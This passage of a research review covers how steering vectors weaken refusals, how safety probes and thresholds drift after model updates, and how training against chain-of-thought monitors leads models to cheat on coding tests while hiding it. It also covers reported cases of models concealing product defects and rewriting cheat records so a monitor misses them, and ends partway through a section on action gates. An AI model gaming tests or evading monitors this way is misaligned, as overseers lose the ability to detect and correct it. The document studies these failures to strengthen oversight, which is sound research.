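|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

The repair also worked against three kinds of attack that the procedure had not used, so it probably does more than defend against particular prompts. The repaired vectors kept most of their intended effect, averaging 105% of the original effect on the smaller Qwen model, 113% on Llama and 88% on the larger Qwen. On the larger Qwen, the figure fell to about 75% when steering towards the trait. False refusals on borderline requests rose by at most about four percentage points compared with the original vectors.

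Both conditions were necessary. In one test on Llama, Li and Kasneci dropped them and used the procedure to improve safety alone. Attack success fell slightly further, but false refusals rose by 50 percentage points and the model lost the trait the vector was meant to produce.

These experiments used open models from 2023 and 2024, none with more than 32 billion weights. Larger models may not be safer in this respect, since Li and colleagues found that the same overlap had a greater effect in the larger Qwen models. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a newer model, Qwen3.5-27B, to write insecure code and took a vector from it. When they added this vector to the ordinary model, the model gave harmful answers in all 16 categories of request they tested, most of them unrelated to code. The result shows that steering can overcome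 a newer model's refusals, but since the vector came from deliberately unsafe training, it doesn't show that a formatting vector would have the same effect.

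## Reading a model's activations after the model has changed

Training and steering change a model's activations, which are a probe's only input. An update that barely alters the model's answers can therefore change how often the probe misses harm or raises a false alarm.

### Fitting a probe and setting its threshold

To build a linear probe for harmful requests, a developer runs labelled prompts through the model and records the activations at one layer, often averaging them over several tokens. This turns each prompt into a list x of several thousand numbers. The developer standardises each number, subtracting its mean over the training prompts and dividing by its standard deviation. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, then finds the coefficients w and the offset b that make the following score the best guide to the labels:

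s(x) = w·x + b

The coefficients define a direction, w, and the score depends only on how far a prompt's activations lie along it. Movement at right angles to w leaves the score unchanged, as Tsatsos (2026) points out in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*.

The developer also has to choose the threshold T. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) sets T so that at most 1% of a stored set of harmless prompts score T or higher. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) instead chooses T to minimise a weighted sum of errors, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a miss. Its findings informed the probes that Google runs on its Gemini models.

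The coefficients, the means and the threshold all come from one version of the model, so the error rates describe only that version. Suppose harmless prompts score 0 on average and harmful ones 3, and both sets of scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 then gives 1% false alarms and catches 75% of harmful prompts. If an update adds 1 to every score, the probe catches 95% of harmful prompts but raises false alarms on 9% of harmless ones. If the update subtracts 1, false alarms almost disappear, but the probe catches only 37% of harmful prompts.

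The order of the scores is the same in all three cases. Researchers usually measure this by the *AUC*, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC here is 0.983 before the updates and after either one.

### Lost or moved

When an update does damage the ordering, the information may have disappeared from the activations or may remain in a different direction. Fitting a new probe to the updated model helps to distinguish the two. If the new probe works as well as the old one did on the old model, the information is still there in a different direction.

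A moderate rotation does little harm. Tsatsos shows that if the two groups of prompts form equal, round clouds and the direction between them turns by an angle θ, the old probe keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation. In the example above, a turn of 30° would lower the AUC from 0.983 to 0.967, and a turn of 60° would lower it to 0.856. At 90° the old probe would do no better than chance, though a refitted one would still work well.

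Information can also be partly lost. *Represented but misread* (2026) studied probes that read a text's authorship from a model's activations. Over the text itself, probes transferred between base and post-trained models with little loss. At the position where the model forms its answer, probes did worse after post-training in four of six model families, even when they were fitted and tested on the same version of the model. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) reports that some deliberate changes to safety training collapse or rotate the separation between harmful and harmless content, while others leave it intact.

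### A benchmark of routine updates

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, fitted probes on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then froze the probes while the models went through twelve kinds of update. Some used *quantization*, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. Others used *LoRA*, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the weights. Developers can keep the add-on separate or merge it into the model. *QLoRA* trains the add-on on a quantized model. With four monitoring tasks, six layers and five repetitions, the benchmark produced 2,520 results.

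| Update | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by at least 0.05 | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization (three families) | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Merging made almost no difference, so the damage came from the new weights and not from how the developer served them. The losses also depended heavily on what the probe was looking for:

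| Probe | AUC before | Median change | AUC fell by at least 0.05 | Median change in detection at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | −6.7 points |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | −10.0 points |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | −11.7 points |
| Requests the model should refuse | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | −3.3 points |

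The high-stakes probe had the largest drop in detection in the last column, even though its AUC hardly changed. That column is noisy because each test had at most about 150 harmless prompts, so 1% of them is only one or two prompts. Still, a small change in AUC can accompany a large loss of detection at a strict threshold.

The personal-information probes degraded most after fine-tuning on privacy tasks. The harmful-request probes degraded mainly after safety fine-tuning and lost only 0.017 after privacy fine-tuning. The refusal probes stayed fairly stable even when the fine-tuning targeted refusals, so retraining a behaviour does not always damage the probe for it.

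Refitting recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC in the 42 cases that Duan examined, so most of the information was still in the activations but had moved. Another repair, *realignment*, takes less work because it needs no labels. The developer runs the same prompts through the old and new models, fits a map from the new activations back to the old ones, and applies it before the frozen probe. Realignment met the benchmark's standard for repair in all 111 cases that needed one, though the standard was lenient and required recovering only half the lost AUC. The personal-information probes returned almost exactly to their original AUC.

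### Probes that transfer

Tsatsos found much smaller losses from updates that appear much larger. He fitted probes on four base models, which have had no chat training, and applied them unchanged to two successors of each: the developer's chat model and a *distilled* model, trained on reasoning text written by the stronger model DeepSeek-R1. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts turned by 17° to 35°, but the AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on a second collection of prompts. The samples were small, and for one distilled model the data are compatible with an AUC loss of about 0.045.

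The probes on the distilled models kept 88% to 98% of the available separation, more than the 82% to 86% that the rotation alone would predict, probably because part of the rotation was in directions that don't affect the probe's output. A new probe fitted on each successor also did better than the original probe had done on the base model, so the successors were easier to read. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports a similar improvement for probes of truthfulness on OLMo-3 models, regardless of the number of labels.

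A successor inherits its base model's internal coordinates, but two separately trained models share none. When Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, moved ordinary probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, the probes did no better than chance. Their portable probes use relative positions instead. They choose several hundred *anchor* examples a₁, a₂ and so on, join the activations from all layers into one vector g(x), and describe each input by its angle to every anchor:

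rᵢ(x) = arccos( g(x)·g(aᵢ) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g(aᵢ)‖) )

Any model can process the same anchors, so a probe fitted on these angles also works on a model of a different size, and moving it requires no labels. Moving the probe to another model lowered the AUC from 0.949 to 0.864 on one safety dataset and from 0.875 to 0.836 on another. These probes also withstood LoRA and QLoRA updates better than ordinary probes.

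The transferred probes did worst on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. A probe that was supposed to predict whether the model would solve a mathematics problem had an AUC of 0.52, while one fitted on GPT-OSS itself reached about 0.79, so the activations contained information that the transferred probe could not extract. An operator could not have detected this failure without labelled results from the new model, so a transferred probe still needs testing even if it doesn't need refitting.

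### Why the studies disagree

| | Duan | Tsatsos | Shire and Kim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update | Small add-ons to chat models | Base models turned into chat or reasoning models | Released versions and training stages |
| Layer | Six, pooled | The best one | The best one |
| Tokens | Last token of a chat-formatted prompt | Last eight tokens of a plain prompt | All tokens of the prompt |
| Change in AUC | Median −0.04 to −0.06 after fine-tuning | −0.011 to +0.027 | At most 0.006 either way |

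The size of the update can't explain the difference, because the heavier updates did less damage. The choice of layer probably matters. Duan's averages include layers that a developer might never use, and Shire and Kim also saw larger losses away from their best layer. The choice of token may matter too, since the last token of a chat prompt is close to where the model forms its answer, and *Represented but misread* found the most change there.

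The task doesn't fully explain the difference either, because Shire and Kim used the same WildGuardMix collection of harmful requests as Duan and got different results. When Shire and Kim ran their own LoRA fine-tuning on a Mistral model, the median loss was about 0.009, a quarter of Duan's, and they could not explain why. Nobody has yet varied these factors one at a time.

### A good ranking with a bad threshold

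All these comparisons use AUC, which does not depend on the threshold. Shire and Kim kept both the probe and its threshold fixed in 18 tests covering 16 public updates. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten tests and fell by more than half in one.

In the largest change, from the Mistral-7B base model to its chat version, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.0% to 15.1% while the AUC fell by less than 0.006. Detection also rose, from 40% to 79%, so the probe had in effect become much more sensitive. Between versions 0.1 and 0.2 of the Mistral chat model, detection instead fell from 74% to 37%, while the AUC moved only from 0.978 to 0.973. A drop in detection is more dangerous than a rise in false alarms, because an operator who sees fewer alarms may think that users are behaving better.

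Eight of the ten increases came from a group of nine tests that mostly covered the change from a base model to a chat model, using plain text without the chat format. The count is therefore weak evidence of how often a routine chat-model update causes problems. Four later training stages in the OLMo and Tulu models changed the false-alarm rate by less than a quarter. This is consistent with *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), where the probe's direction was almost identical across OLMo's post-trained versions but had a cosine similarity of only 0.72 to 0.83 with the base model's. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), probe accuracy on an older OLMo model also changed most at the first stage of post-training.

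Most of the threshold failures occur because the average score of harmless prompts shifts and the spread of those scores changes. These two changes alone predicted the change in the false-alarm rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 preregistered cases, including 17 of the 22 where the rate moved substantially.

Tsatsos's results show the same problem. At their untuned default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones. His finding that probes transfer therefore applies to how they rank prompts, and an operator can't assume that the alarm rate will also transfer.

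### What the operator needs to know

Whoever runs a probe needs to know about every change to the model's weights, including changes meant to improve safety. Shire and Kim briefly fine-tuned one model on general instructions and, separately, on safety data. At the worst layer, the false-alarm rate rose to 1.6 times its target after the general training and to 21 times its target after the safety training. They ran each kind of training only once, but the result suggests that a team improving a model's refusals could cause many more false alarms for the monitoring team.

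How developers change the model can also matter. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, taught Qwen3-14B new behaviours in two ways. They then tested probes that they had fitted on the original model to distinguish real things from fictional ones. Training the chat model directly lowered the probes' AUC from 0.84 to 0.75. Training the base model and adding the resulting weight change to the chat model gave an AUC of 0.83. The two methods differed much less on a larger Llama model. Using the probe's score as a training signal is a harder case, although *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that refitted probes could still detect what a frozen one missed.

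Steering can upset a threshold too. If a developer adds αv at the layer that the probe reads, with v in the probe's standardised units, the new score is:

w·(x + αv) + b = s(x) + α w·v

Steering at the probe's layer shifts every score by the same amount, so the AUC stays the same but the threshold is no longer right. In the earlier example, steering with α w·v = −1 would cut detection from 75% to 37%. A vector at right angles to w avoids this at that layer, but *Steering Awareness* (2025) notes that steering affects all later layers, where the shift need not be uniform. A probe at an earlier layer gives the same score for the same prompt, though steering may change the text the model then writes. Steering can also ruin the ranking of scores. In *SteeringFrames* (2026), one form of steering through the model's input lowered the AUC of a reading along the refusal direction from 0.99 to 0.55.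 The operator therefore needs to know when steering is on, at which layer and how strongly, and to measure the probe under each setting.

The easiest check after any change is to run the stored harmless prompts through the new model and count how many reach the old threshold. In Shire and Kim's tests across many layers, this gave some false warnings but caught 94% of the cases where the false-alarm rate had doubled or halved, compared with 2% for a check based on AUC. Resetting the threshold on 1,000 such prompts brought the false-alarm rate back to within a few percent of its target. Realignment did not do this reliably, leaving the rate off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with one way of fitting the map and in 13 of 27 with another.

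Resetting the threshold doesn't restore detection. In the largest Mistral case, detection ended at 35%, below the original 40%. The operator also can't measure the miss rate with harmless prompts, so the operator has to keep labelled harmful prompts and run those through the new model too.

If detection is still too low, the operator can refit the detector. Tsatsos needed only 450 labelled prompts, and Shire and Kim used 4,000. Labels that describe the prompt remain valid, so the main work is running the prompts through the new model. But if the labels describe the model's responses, somebody has to judge the new model's responses, which will be different.

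Kramár and colleagues found that a simple linear probe trained on short prompts missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones. Training a more complex probe on long inputs fixed this but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Redesigned probes trained only on short text were nearly as accurate overall, which makes refitting affordable for a company that updates its models often.

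## Training pressure on the signals that monitors read

Refitting a probe usually makes it work again after an ordinary update, because the update did not reward the model for becoming harder to read. But when the reward depends on a monitor's output, training favours any change that keeps the monitor from flagging the model. The model can learn to stop misbehaving, or to keep misbehaving without producing the signal that the monitor detects.

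### Two ways to silence an alarm

Suppose a model cheats on a share c of its tasks. The monitor flags a share r of the cheats, which is its *recall* (one minus its miss rate), and a share f of the honest attempts. The share of all attempts that it flags is:

F = c r + (1 − c) f

If a model cheats on 50% of attempts, a monitor with 90% recall and no false alarms flags 45% of attempts. If training then lowers the flag rate to 4.5%, cheating may have fallen to 5% with recall unchanged, or it may still be 50% with recall down to 9%. The developer needs a separate measure of cheating to tell which happened.

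Penalising a model when a monitor flags it for cheating can train it to hide the cheating instead of working honestly. For example, a model might solve a hard programming task properly 10% of the time but always be able to pass by tampering with the tests. If the reward requires passing the tests without a flag, honest attempts receive it one time in ten and open cheats almost never do. Cheats with innocent-looking reasoning receive it every time, so training will reinforce them once the model happens to produce a few. On easier tasks, honest work is rewarded just as often, and the penalty can do real good.

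### OpenAI's experiment of March 2025

The first clear demonstration came from OpenAI, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues. The paper starts with evidence that chains of thought are worth protecting. While OpenAI was training what was then its most advanced model, the model found two ways to pass coding tasks without doing the work. A monitor built on the older GPT-4o caught 95% of these cheats when it read the reasoning and the actions, but only 60% when it read the actions alone.

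The researchers then trained a less advanced agent on coding tasks that it could pass by editing the tests, which its instructions forbade. Software counted an attempt as cheating if it passed the edited tests but failed the original ones. This gave the researchers a measure of cheating separate from the monitor, which developers usually lack. The monitor in this experiment read only the chain of thought.

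An agent rewarded only for passing the tests cheated more and more, but it stated its plan openly in its reasoning, and the monitor's recall approached 100%. An agent that also lost its reward when the monitor flagged it solved more tasks honestly and cheated less than the first agent. However, it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor's recall fell to near zero. In one example, the agent reasons about several ways to repair the code, then rewrites a test so that it always passes.

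Baker and colleagues also used the monitor as a filter, without training on it. The filter sampled up to 32 attempts and returned the first one that the monitor accepted. Early in training, the penalised agent produced more honest solutions under this filter than the unpenalised agent did, and cheated no more often. About a quarter of the way through, the number of cheats that got past the filter began to rise quickly for the penalised agent, while it stayed low for the unpenalised one. Midway through training, however, the filter often rejected all 32 of the unpenalised agent's attempts.

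These were simple cheats, and a monitor that could see the edited test could have caught them much more easily. A complicated cheat might need reasoning that is hard to disguise. But the researchers could tell when the concealment began only because they had built tasks with a cheat that software could recognise. A developer without such a measure would not know when to stop. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) therefore recommended against strong pressure on chains of thought. Companies that want to show users presentable reasoning can have a separate model summarise it instead of putting pressure on the original.

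### When only the answer is rewarded

Training can change a model's reasoning even when the reasoning isn't scored. Reinforcement learning makes every part of a successful attempt more likely, including the reasoning before the answer, and the same weights produce both. Baker and colleagues list several ways that pressure could reach the reasoning indirectly. Training answers to follow a usage policy may also change how the model reasons. A length penalty may push some of the reasoning into the activations, where a monitor that reads text can't see it. Even fixing the bugs that a monitor finds exerts slight pressure, because exploiting the bugs it misses still earns reward.

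Yan and Hewitt (2026) tested this directly in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. They trained three open models on three tasks, once with a correct reward and once with a flawed one. Neither reward scored the models' reasoning. In the first task, the instructions set a word limit, and the flawed reward favored exceeding it. In the second, the model judged pairs of answers that people liked equally, and the flawed reward favored choosing whichever came from Google's Gemini. In the third, the model wrote programs, and the flawed reward favored passing some but not all of the tests.

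Models trained with the flawed reward cheated in 87% of attempts on average, compared with 5% for models trained without it. A monitor that read the task and the reasoning flagged only 18% of the cheats. Some models reasoned mostly about how to stay within the word limit, then wrote answers three times over it.

The experiment also measured how well a monitor could tell which reward a model had been trained on. The score, defined in *Monitoring Monitorability*, is the monitor's recall multiplied by the share of innocent cases it does not flag. The average was 0.17 out of 1, which is lower than the 0.25 expected from flipping a coin. This is partly because a monitor that seldom flags anything gets a low score.

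The comparison shows that a model's reasoning can stop matching its behaviour even when training doesn't punish the reasoning. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues likewise found in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* that concealment can arise with no pressure on the reasoning. But the 18% is not an estimate for real training runs. The flawed rewards contradicted the instructions, and the programming one gave no reward for a fully correct program, whereas most real scoring errors also reward good work. Exceeding a word limit also takes little thought, so there may not have been much reasoning to expose.

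Yan and Hewitt propose adding a description of what the reward favors to the model's prompt during training. To get this description, they collect attempts that received different rewards, have a language model suggest rules that might explain the differences, and keep the one that most helps an untrained model score well. Monitorability rose by an average of 0.24 or 0.42, depending on which of two scores they used, and the model's reasoning began to include statements such as "We need to produce buggy solution". The method makes the flaw in the reward much easier to find, but it doesn't stop the cheating.

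Evidence from the largest models is mixed. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that monitorability rose early in two of the company's frontier training runs and then changed little. Nine months later, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, as quoted in the essay *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, reported a decrease from earlier models. OpenAI attributes the decrease to the model's greater ability and says that it put no direct pressure on the reasoning. The essay agrees that ability explains much of the decrease but argues that the decrease is too large for past trends to fully explain. If OpenAI is right, monitors can become much less effective even when a company keeps them out of training.

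### How Anthropic exposed reasoning to its reward code

Developers have also applied direct pressure by accident. In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had let the code that computes rewards read the model's chains of thought. The error affected about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes, all of which involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, or a small set of science and mathematics tasks. In some cases the code included preference models, which score the quality of a response. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic gives no percentage for either.

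Anthropic doesn't know whether the training error changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but considers it plausible that the error had some effect on the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets. In one test, the model had to complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. It succeeded about 3.8% of the time when it wrote long chains of thought, up from roughly zero for earlier models. Either the error or greater ability could explain the increase, and Anthropic had no copy of the model trained without the error to compare. In a more reassuring test, replacing the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase did not worsen its results, so it was not relying on meaning hidden in the wording, at least on those problems.

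Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, counts three such lapses, including this one, in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT stands for chain of thought). Claude Opus 4's reasoning was exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not settled whether it wanted to avoid this. A separate error exposed less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, near the end of training. Redwood argues that Anthropic should have reworked its process after finding the smaller error, since the 8% error went on to affect another model.

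The criticism is persuasive because the check would have taken little work. If 8% of episodes are faulty, a random sample of 100 has a more than 99.9% chance (1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰) of containing at least one, so someone who read what the reward code received in those episodes and knew what to look for would almost certainly have noticed. The same audit would have had about a 1% chance of catching the smaller error. For faults of that size, Redwood Research suggests an automated test that alters only the reasoning in a recorded episode and checks whether the reward changes. It estimates that a reasonably reliable process would take a couple of person-weeks, but acknowledges that it is speculating about how Anthropic works internally.

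Redwood also gives reasons not to overstate the episode's importance. Anthropic's risk report relies very little on readable reasoning, so protecting it was not a priority. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood believes that Claude's reasoning reveals less than that of OpenAI's models, but the accidents may not be the main reason. He suspects that Claude doesn't distinguish sharply between its reasoning and its answers, so ordinary training on answers shapes both.

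### OpenAI's own accident, and an outside review

The same article praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of training. OpenAI then built a system to detect automatically when the language models that grade training attempts had been shown a model's chain of thought. It ran the system over past training and found that this had happened with several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of attempts.

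OpenAI concluded that the exposure probably did little harm. It showed an early draft of its analysis to Redwood, whose assessment is *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. OpenAI's case rests on the following evidence:

- Graders that could see the reasoning agreed with graders that couldn't about as often as two of the latter agreed with each other when their prompts differed slightly.
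- The models' monitorability score stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but it did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.
- In experiments that put pressure on reasoning deliberately, various amounts of training failed to change the properties that OpenAI measured. All but one of these experiments involved more affected samples than any of the released models.

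Redwood Research mostly agrees and says this evidence removed about 80% of the concern it would otherwise have had. Its remaining concern is about effects too small or too specific for these tests to detect. Two blind graders with different prompts might disagree 3% of the time, which would hide a 1% disagreement caused by seeing the reasoning. Small effects may matter because frontier training runs are so large.

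The review describes a hypothetical case in which the model's reasoning mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marks those attempts down. That would be about 15 in every million attempts overall (the review's figure is ten times too high because of an arithmetic error). Training could still teach the model to leave such remarks out, while every other feature of its reasoning, and so its monitorability score, stayed the same. Redwood puts the chance of something like this at perhaps 3%. A monitor would probably still catch harmful actions that needed explicit planning, but researchers would lose a warning about the model's aims, and later models trained on its output might also learn to omit such remarks.

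How convincing the analysis is depends on how much the reader trusts OpenAI. The review judges it very reasonable if the unpublished details are favourable, and "absolutely not convincing" if OpenAI chose what to report in order to reassure people. OpenAI answered the reviewers' most important questions by adding information to its post, but it kept the size of the training run secret for commercial reasons. Without that figure, outsiders can't work out how much pressure training put on the reasoning.

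### Training against a probe that keeps up

The evidence so far is about monitors that stand still while the model changes. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* compares frozen probes with probes that researchers refit after every update to the model. They used the probe as the only signal for improving behaviour. A probe gives each token a score z, which is positive when it detects the unwanted property, and training minimises the average of:

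max(0, 1 + z)

The penalty disappears once the score falls to −1 or below. A second term keeps the model close to its original behaviour on harmless requests.

With a frozen probe, the penalty fell to zero while the models kept giving harmful answers, because their activations had crossed the probe's boundary without a change in behaviour. Refitting the probe prevented this by moving the boundary with the activations, and harmful answers fell substantially. In a separate experiment on honesty, Qwen3-14B's score on a test of lying under pressure rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe, with no loss in general ability.

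Probes could also still detect the unwanted property after training. Newly fitted probes had an AUC of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 on the two original models, and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, compared with 0.99. However, these probes were applied to a fixed set of labelled answers. Their high scores show that the model still represents the difference between harmful and harmless text, but are weaker evidence that a probe would detect harm in the trained model's own writing.

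A probe can detect a bad answer but can't specify what a good one looks like. As a result, after the harmfulness training the selected models explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. They often reinterpreted the request (one model, asked about a bomb, gave a recipe for chicken fajitas), and a large share of the answers were broken text, especially from the Mistral model. The honesty training did not have this problem. All three models were small, with 7 to 14 billion weights, and none of the attacks tested was designed to defeat this kind of training.

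### Making reasoning informative again

For chains of thought, the most promising approach rewards reasoning that helps to predict the answer and doesn't involve a monitor. In their paper on information theory, Anwar and colleagues show why this might help. Let I be the mutual information between the reasoning and some property of the answer, given the prompt, which measures how much the reasoning reveals about that property beyond what the prompt already does. Reading the reasoning can improve a monitor's accuracy by at most √(2I). If I is zero, even a perfect monitor gains nothing. A positive I doesn't guarantee an improvement, because the monitor may be unable to interpret the information in the reasoning.

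In one experiment, researchers trained a model on mathematics problems with a faulty scorer that accepted any negative number as correct. They also rewarded the model for satisfying a monitor that read its reasoning. On one problem, the model reached 1/2 in its reasoning but answered −50, and the monitor failed to catch this. When the researchers added a reward for informative reasoning, the model reached 1/2 again and gave that as its answer. The correct answer was 1/5, so the model was still wrong, but its answer now matched its reasoning.

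A later paper applies the idea as a separate stage of training that can repair a model whose reasoning has already become misleading. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, have the model make n attempts at each prompt x. If attempt i has reasoning zᵢ and answer oᵢ, its reward is:

log p(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log [ (1/n) Σ p(oᵢ | x, zₖ) ]

The sum runs over the reasoning of all n attempts, and the paper also divides by the answer's length. Suppose there are four attempts, and one answer has probability 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after the reasoning of each other attempt. The average is 0.275, so the reward is log(0.8/0.275), or about 1.07. If the answer were equally likely after all four, a reader would learn nothing about it from the reasoning, and the reward would be zero.

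The full method also caps the reward for the most informative quarter of attempts, so that training concentrates on the rest, and limits how much the model may change the answers that follow from a given piece of reasoning. Without that limit, the model could earn the reward by giving words new private meanings.

They tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned, through earlier training against a monitor, to cheat on programming tasks and hide it. Cheating meant passing the tests the model could see but failing a hidden one.

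| Further training | Cheating | Correct programs | Recall on cheats | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Full method | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| Without the limit on changed answers | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Reward for longer reasoning only | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |

Before the repair, the monitor flagged cheating programs less often than other programs. Longer reasoning alone achieved little, but the full method raised recall to 37.4% with hardly any more false alarms. Dropping the limit raised recall to 54.5%, but the monitor then flagged a fifth of the programs that didn't cheat, and the model wrote far fewer correct programs. These results also varied a lot between runs.

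Even after the full method was applied, nearly two-thirds of the remaining cheats went undetected. Undetected cheats fell from about 85% of all attempts to about 17%, mostly because the model cheated less. The share of attempts that the monitor flagged rose from about 1.6% to 13%, so a developer who tracked only the number of flags would have thought that the method had made the model worse.

The method also worked on damage from other causes. Researchers had trained GPT-OSS-120B, without rewarding it for hiding anything, on invented documents that taught it to conceal product defects from customers and warned that a monitor was reading its reasoning. After the repair, the share of real defects it denied fell from 55.6% to 24.5%, and the monitor's recall on these denials rose from 39.5% to 93.1%. When the damage came from training the model to reason more briefly, the method recovered 56%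 of the lost monitorability on a set of science questions and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the lost monitorability.

Anwar and colleagues have not yet shown whether the improvement persists after further training or against a model that adapts to evade monitoring. The method also requires a lot of compute for agents that take many steps, because it samples and scores alternatives along the way.

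### What a ban on training against monitors protects

Many safety researchers hold that developers should never train on the tools they use to inspect a model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls doing so "the most forbidden technique". The case for a ban is strongest when a monitor is the only way to detect some kind of misbehaviour. If developers train on that monitor and it then flags nothing, the model may have stopped misbehaving or may have learned to evade the monitor, and they have no other way to tell which. Keeping the monitor out of training also preserves its ability to reveal problems that nobody thought to test for.

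Some claims about monitors depend on the ban. Anthropic had Mythos Preview rewrite records of cheating so that the monitor watching its training would be less likely to notice. After a single rewrite, the monitor still rated every cheat as a severe problem. When Mythos Preview could see the monitor's reasoning and make up to 50 edits, about 40% of the cheats dropped below that rating. Anthropic considers the repeated-edit test unrealistically harsh because it does not train against this monitor. In contract terms, that is an assumption, and the accident with the reward code shows that such an assumption can easily fail unnoticed.

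A strict ban is hard to define, though, because developers act on what monitors find. Anthropic's practice resembles how researchers keep test data separate from training data. When a monitor reveals a problem, staff look for its cause and build a small test that reproduces it. They develop a fix against that test, train on data from a third source, and never train on the monitor or tune the fix against it. Some information about the monitor still enters training, because staff fix only the problems it finds, but much less than if every flag changed the reward.

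The ban also rules out the early gains in OpenAI's experiment and the improvement in honesty from refitted probes. The researchers who ran the probe experiments think their results are evidence against an absolute ban, and agree with the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda that more experiments are needed. The ban may also require more compute, which Baker and colleagues call a *monitorability tax*. OpenAI found, for example, that a smaller model that reasons for longer can be easier to monitor than a larger one of similar ability, but takes more compute to run. The ban does not address indirect pressure. It allows developers to reward informative reasoning, because that reward does not depend on a monitor.

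The evidence better fits a narrower rule, under which a developer can reasonably train on a monitor if someone keeps refitting it and a separate measure of behaviour shows whether the misbehaviour has declined. At least one other monitor should be kept out of training and should read a different signal. If two monitors read the same chain of thought and training removes signs of misbehaviour from it, both will miss the misbehaviour, even if only one of them affected the reward. In OpenAI's experiment, a second chain-of-thought monitor would have found little, but any monitor that read the agent's actions could have seen the edited tests.

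## Blocking actions, and how a learning agent adapts to the block

An action gate checks an agent's proposed actions and can stop them before they take effect. It needs rules that describe harm correctly, but it doesn't depend on the agent having honest reasoning or stable activations. An agent trained with a gate in place may come to rely on it or learn to avoid it.

### From a proposed action to a decision

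*AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a small language for writing a gate's rules. Each rule has a *trigger*, the event that activates it, such as a money transfer; a *check*, a list of conditions written as ordinary code; and an *enforcement*, the action the gate takes if all the conditions are true.

Suppose a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. The model proposes the transfer, and the software running the agent pauses before carrying it out. It finds the rules triggered by transfers and evaluates their conditions, using the user's request and the steps so far. If Bob is the user's son, no rule applies and the money goes out, but if he is a new colleague, a rule about recipients outside the family applies and the software asks the user to confirm. Other rules can end the task, substitute a fixed action, or tell the model which rule it broke and have it plan again. Evaluating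 the conditions took one to three milliseconds, in tasks that lasted 10 to 25 seconds.

In tests on a household robot agent, the gate stopped every dangerous instruction. Without it, the agent had carried out up to 79% of them, depending on the type of hazard. The agent's success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3% with the gate. A coding agent tried to run 422 programs in response to risky instructions, and the gate flagged 333. People then judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless and allowed them. Of the 89 programs the gate let through, 58 belonged to two categories in which the agent had not produced the requested flaw.

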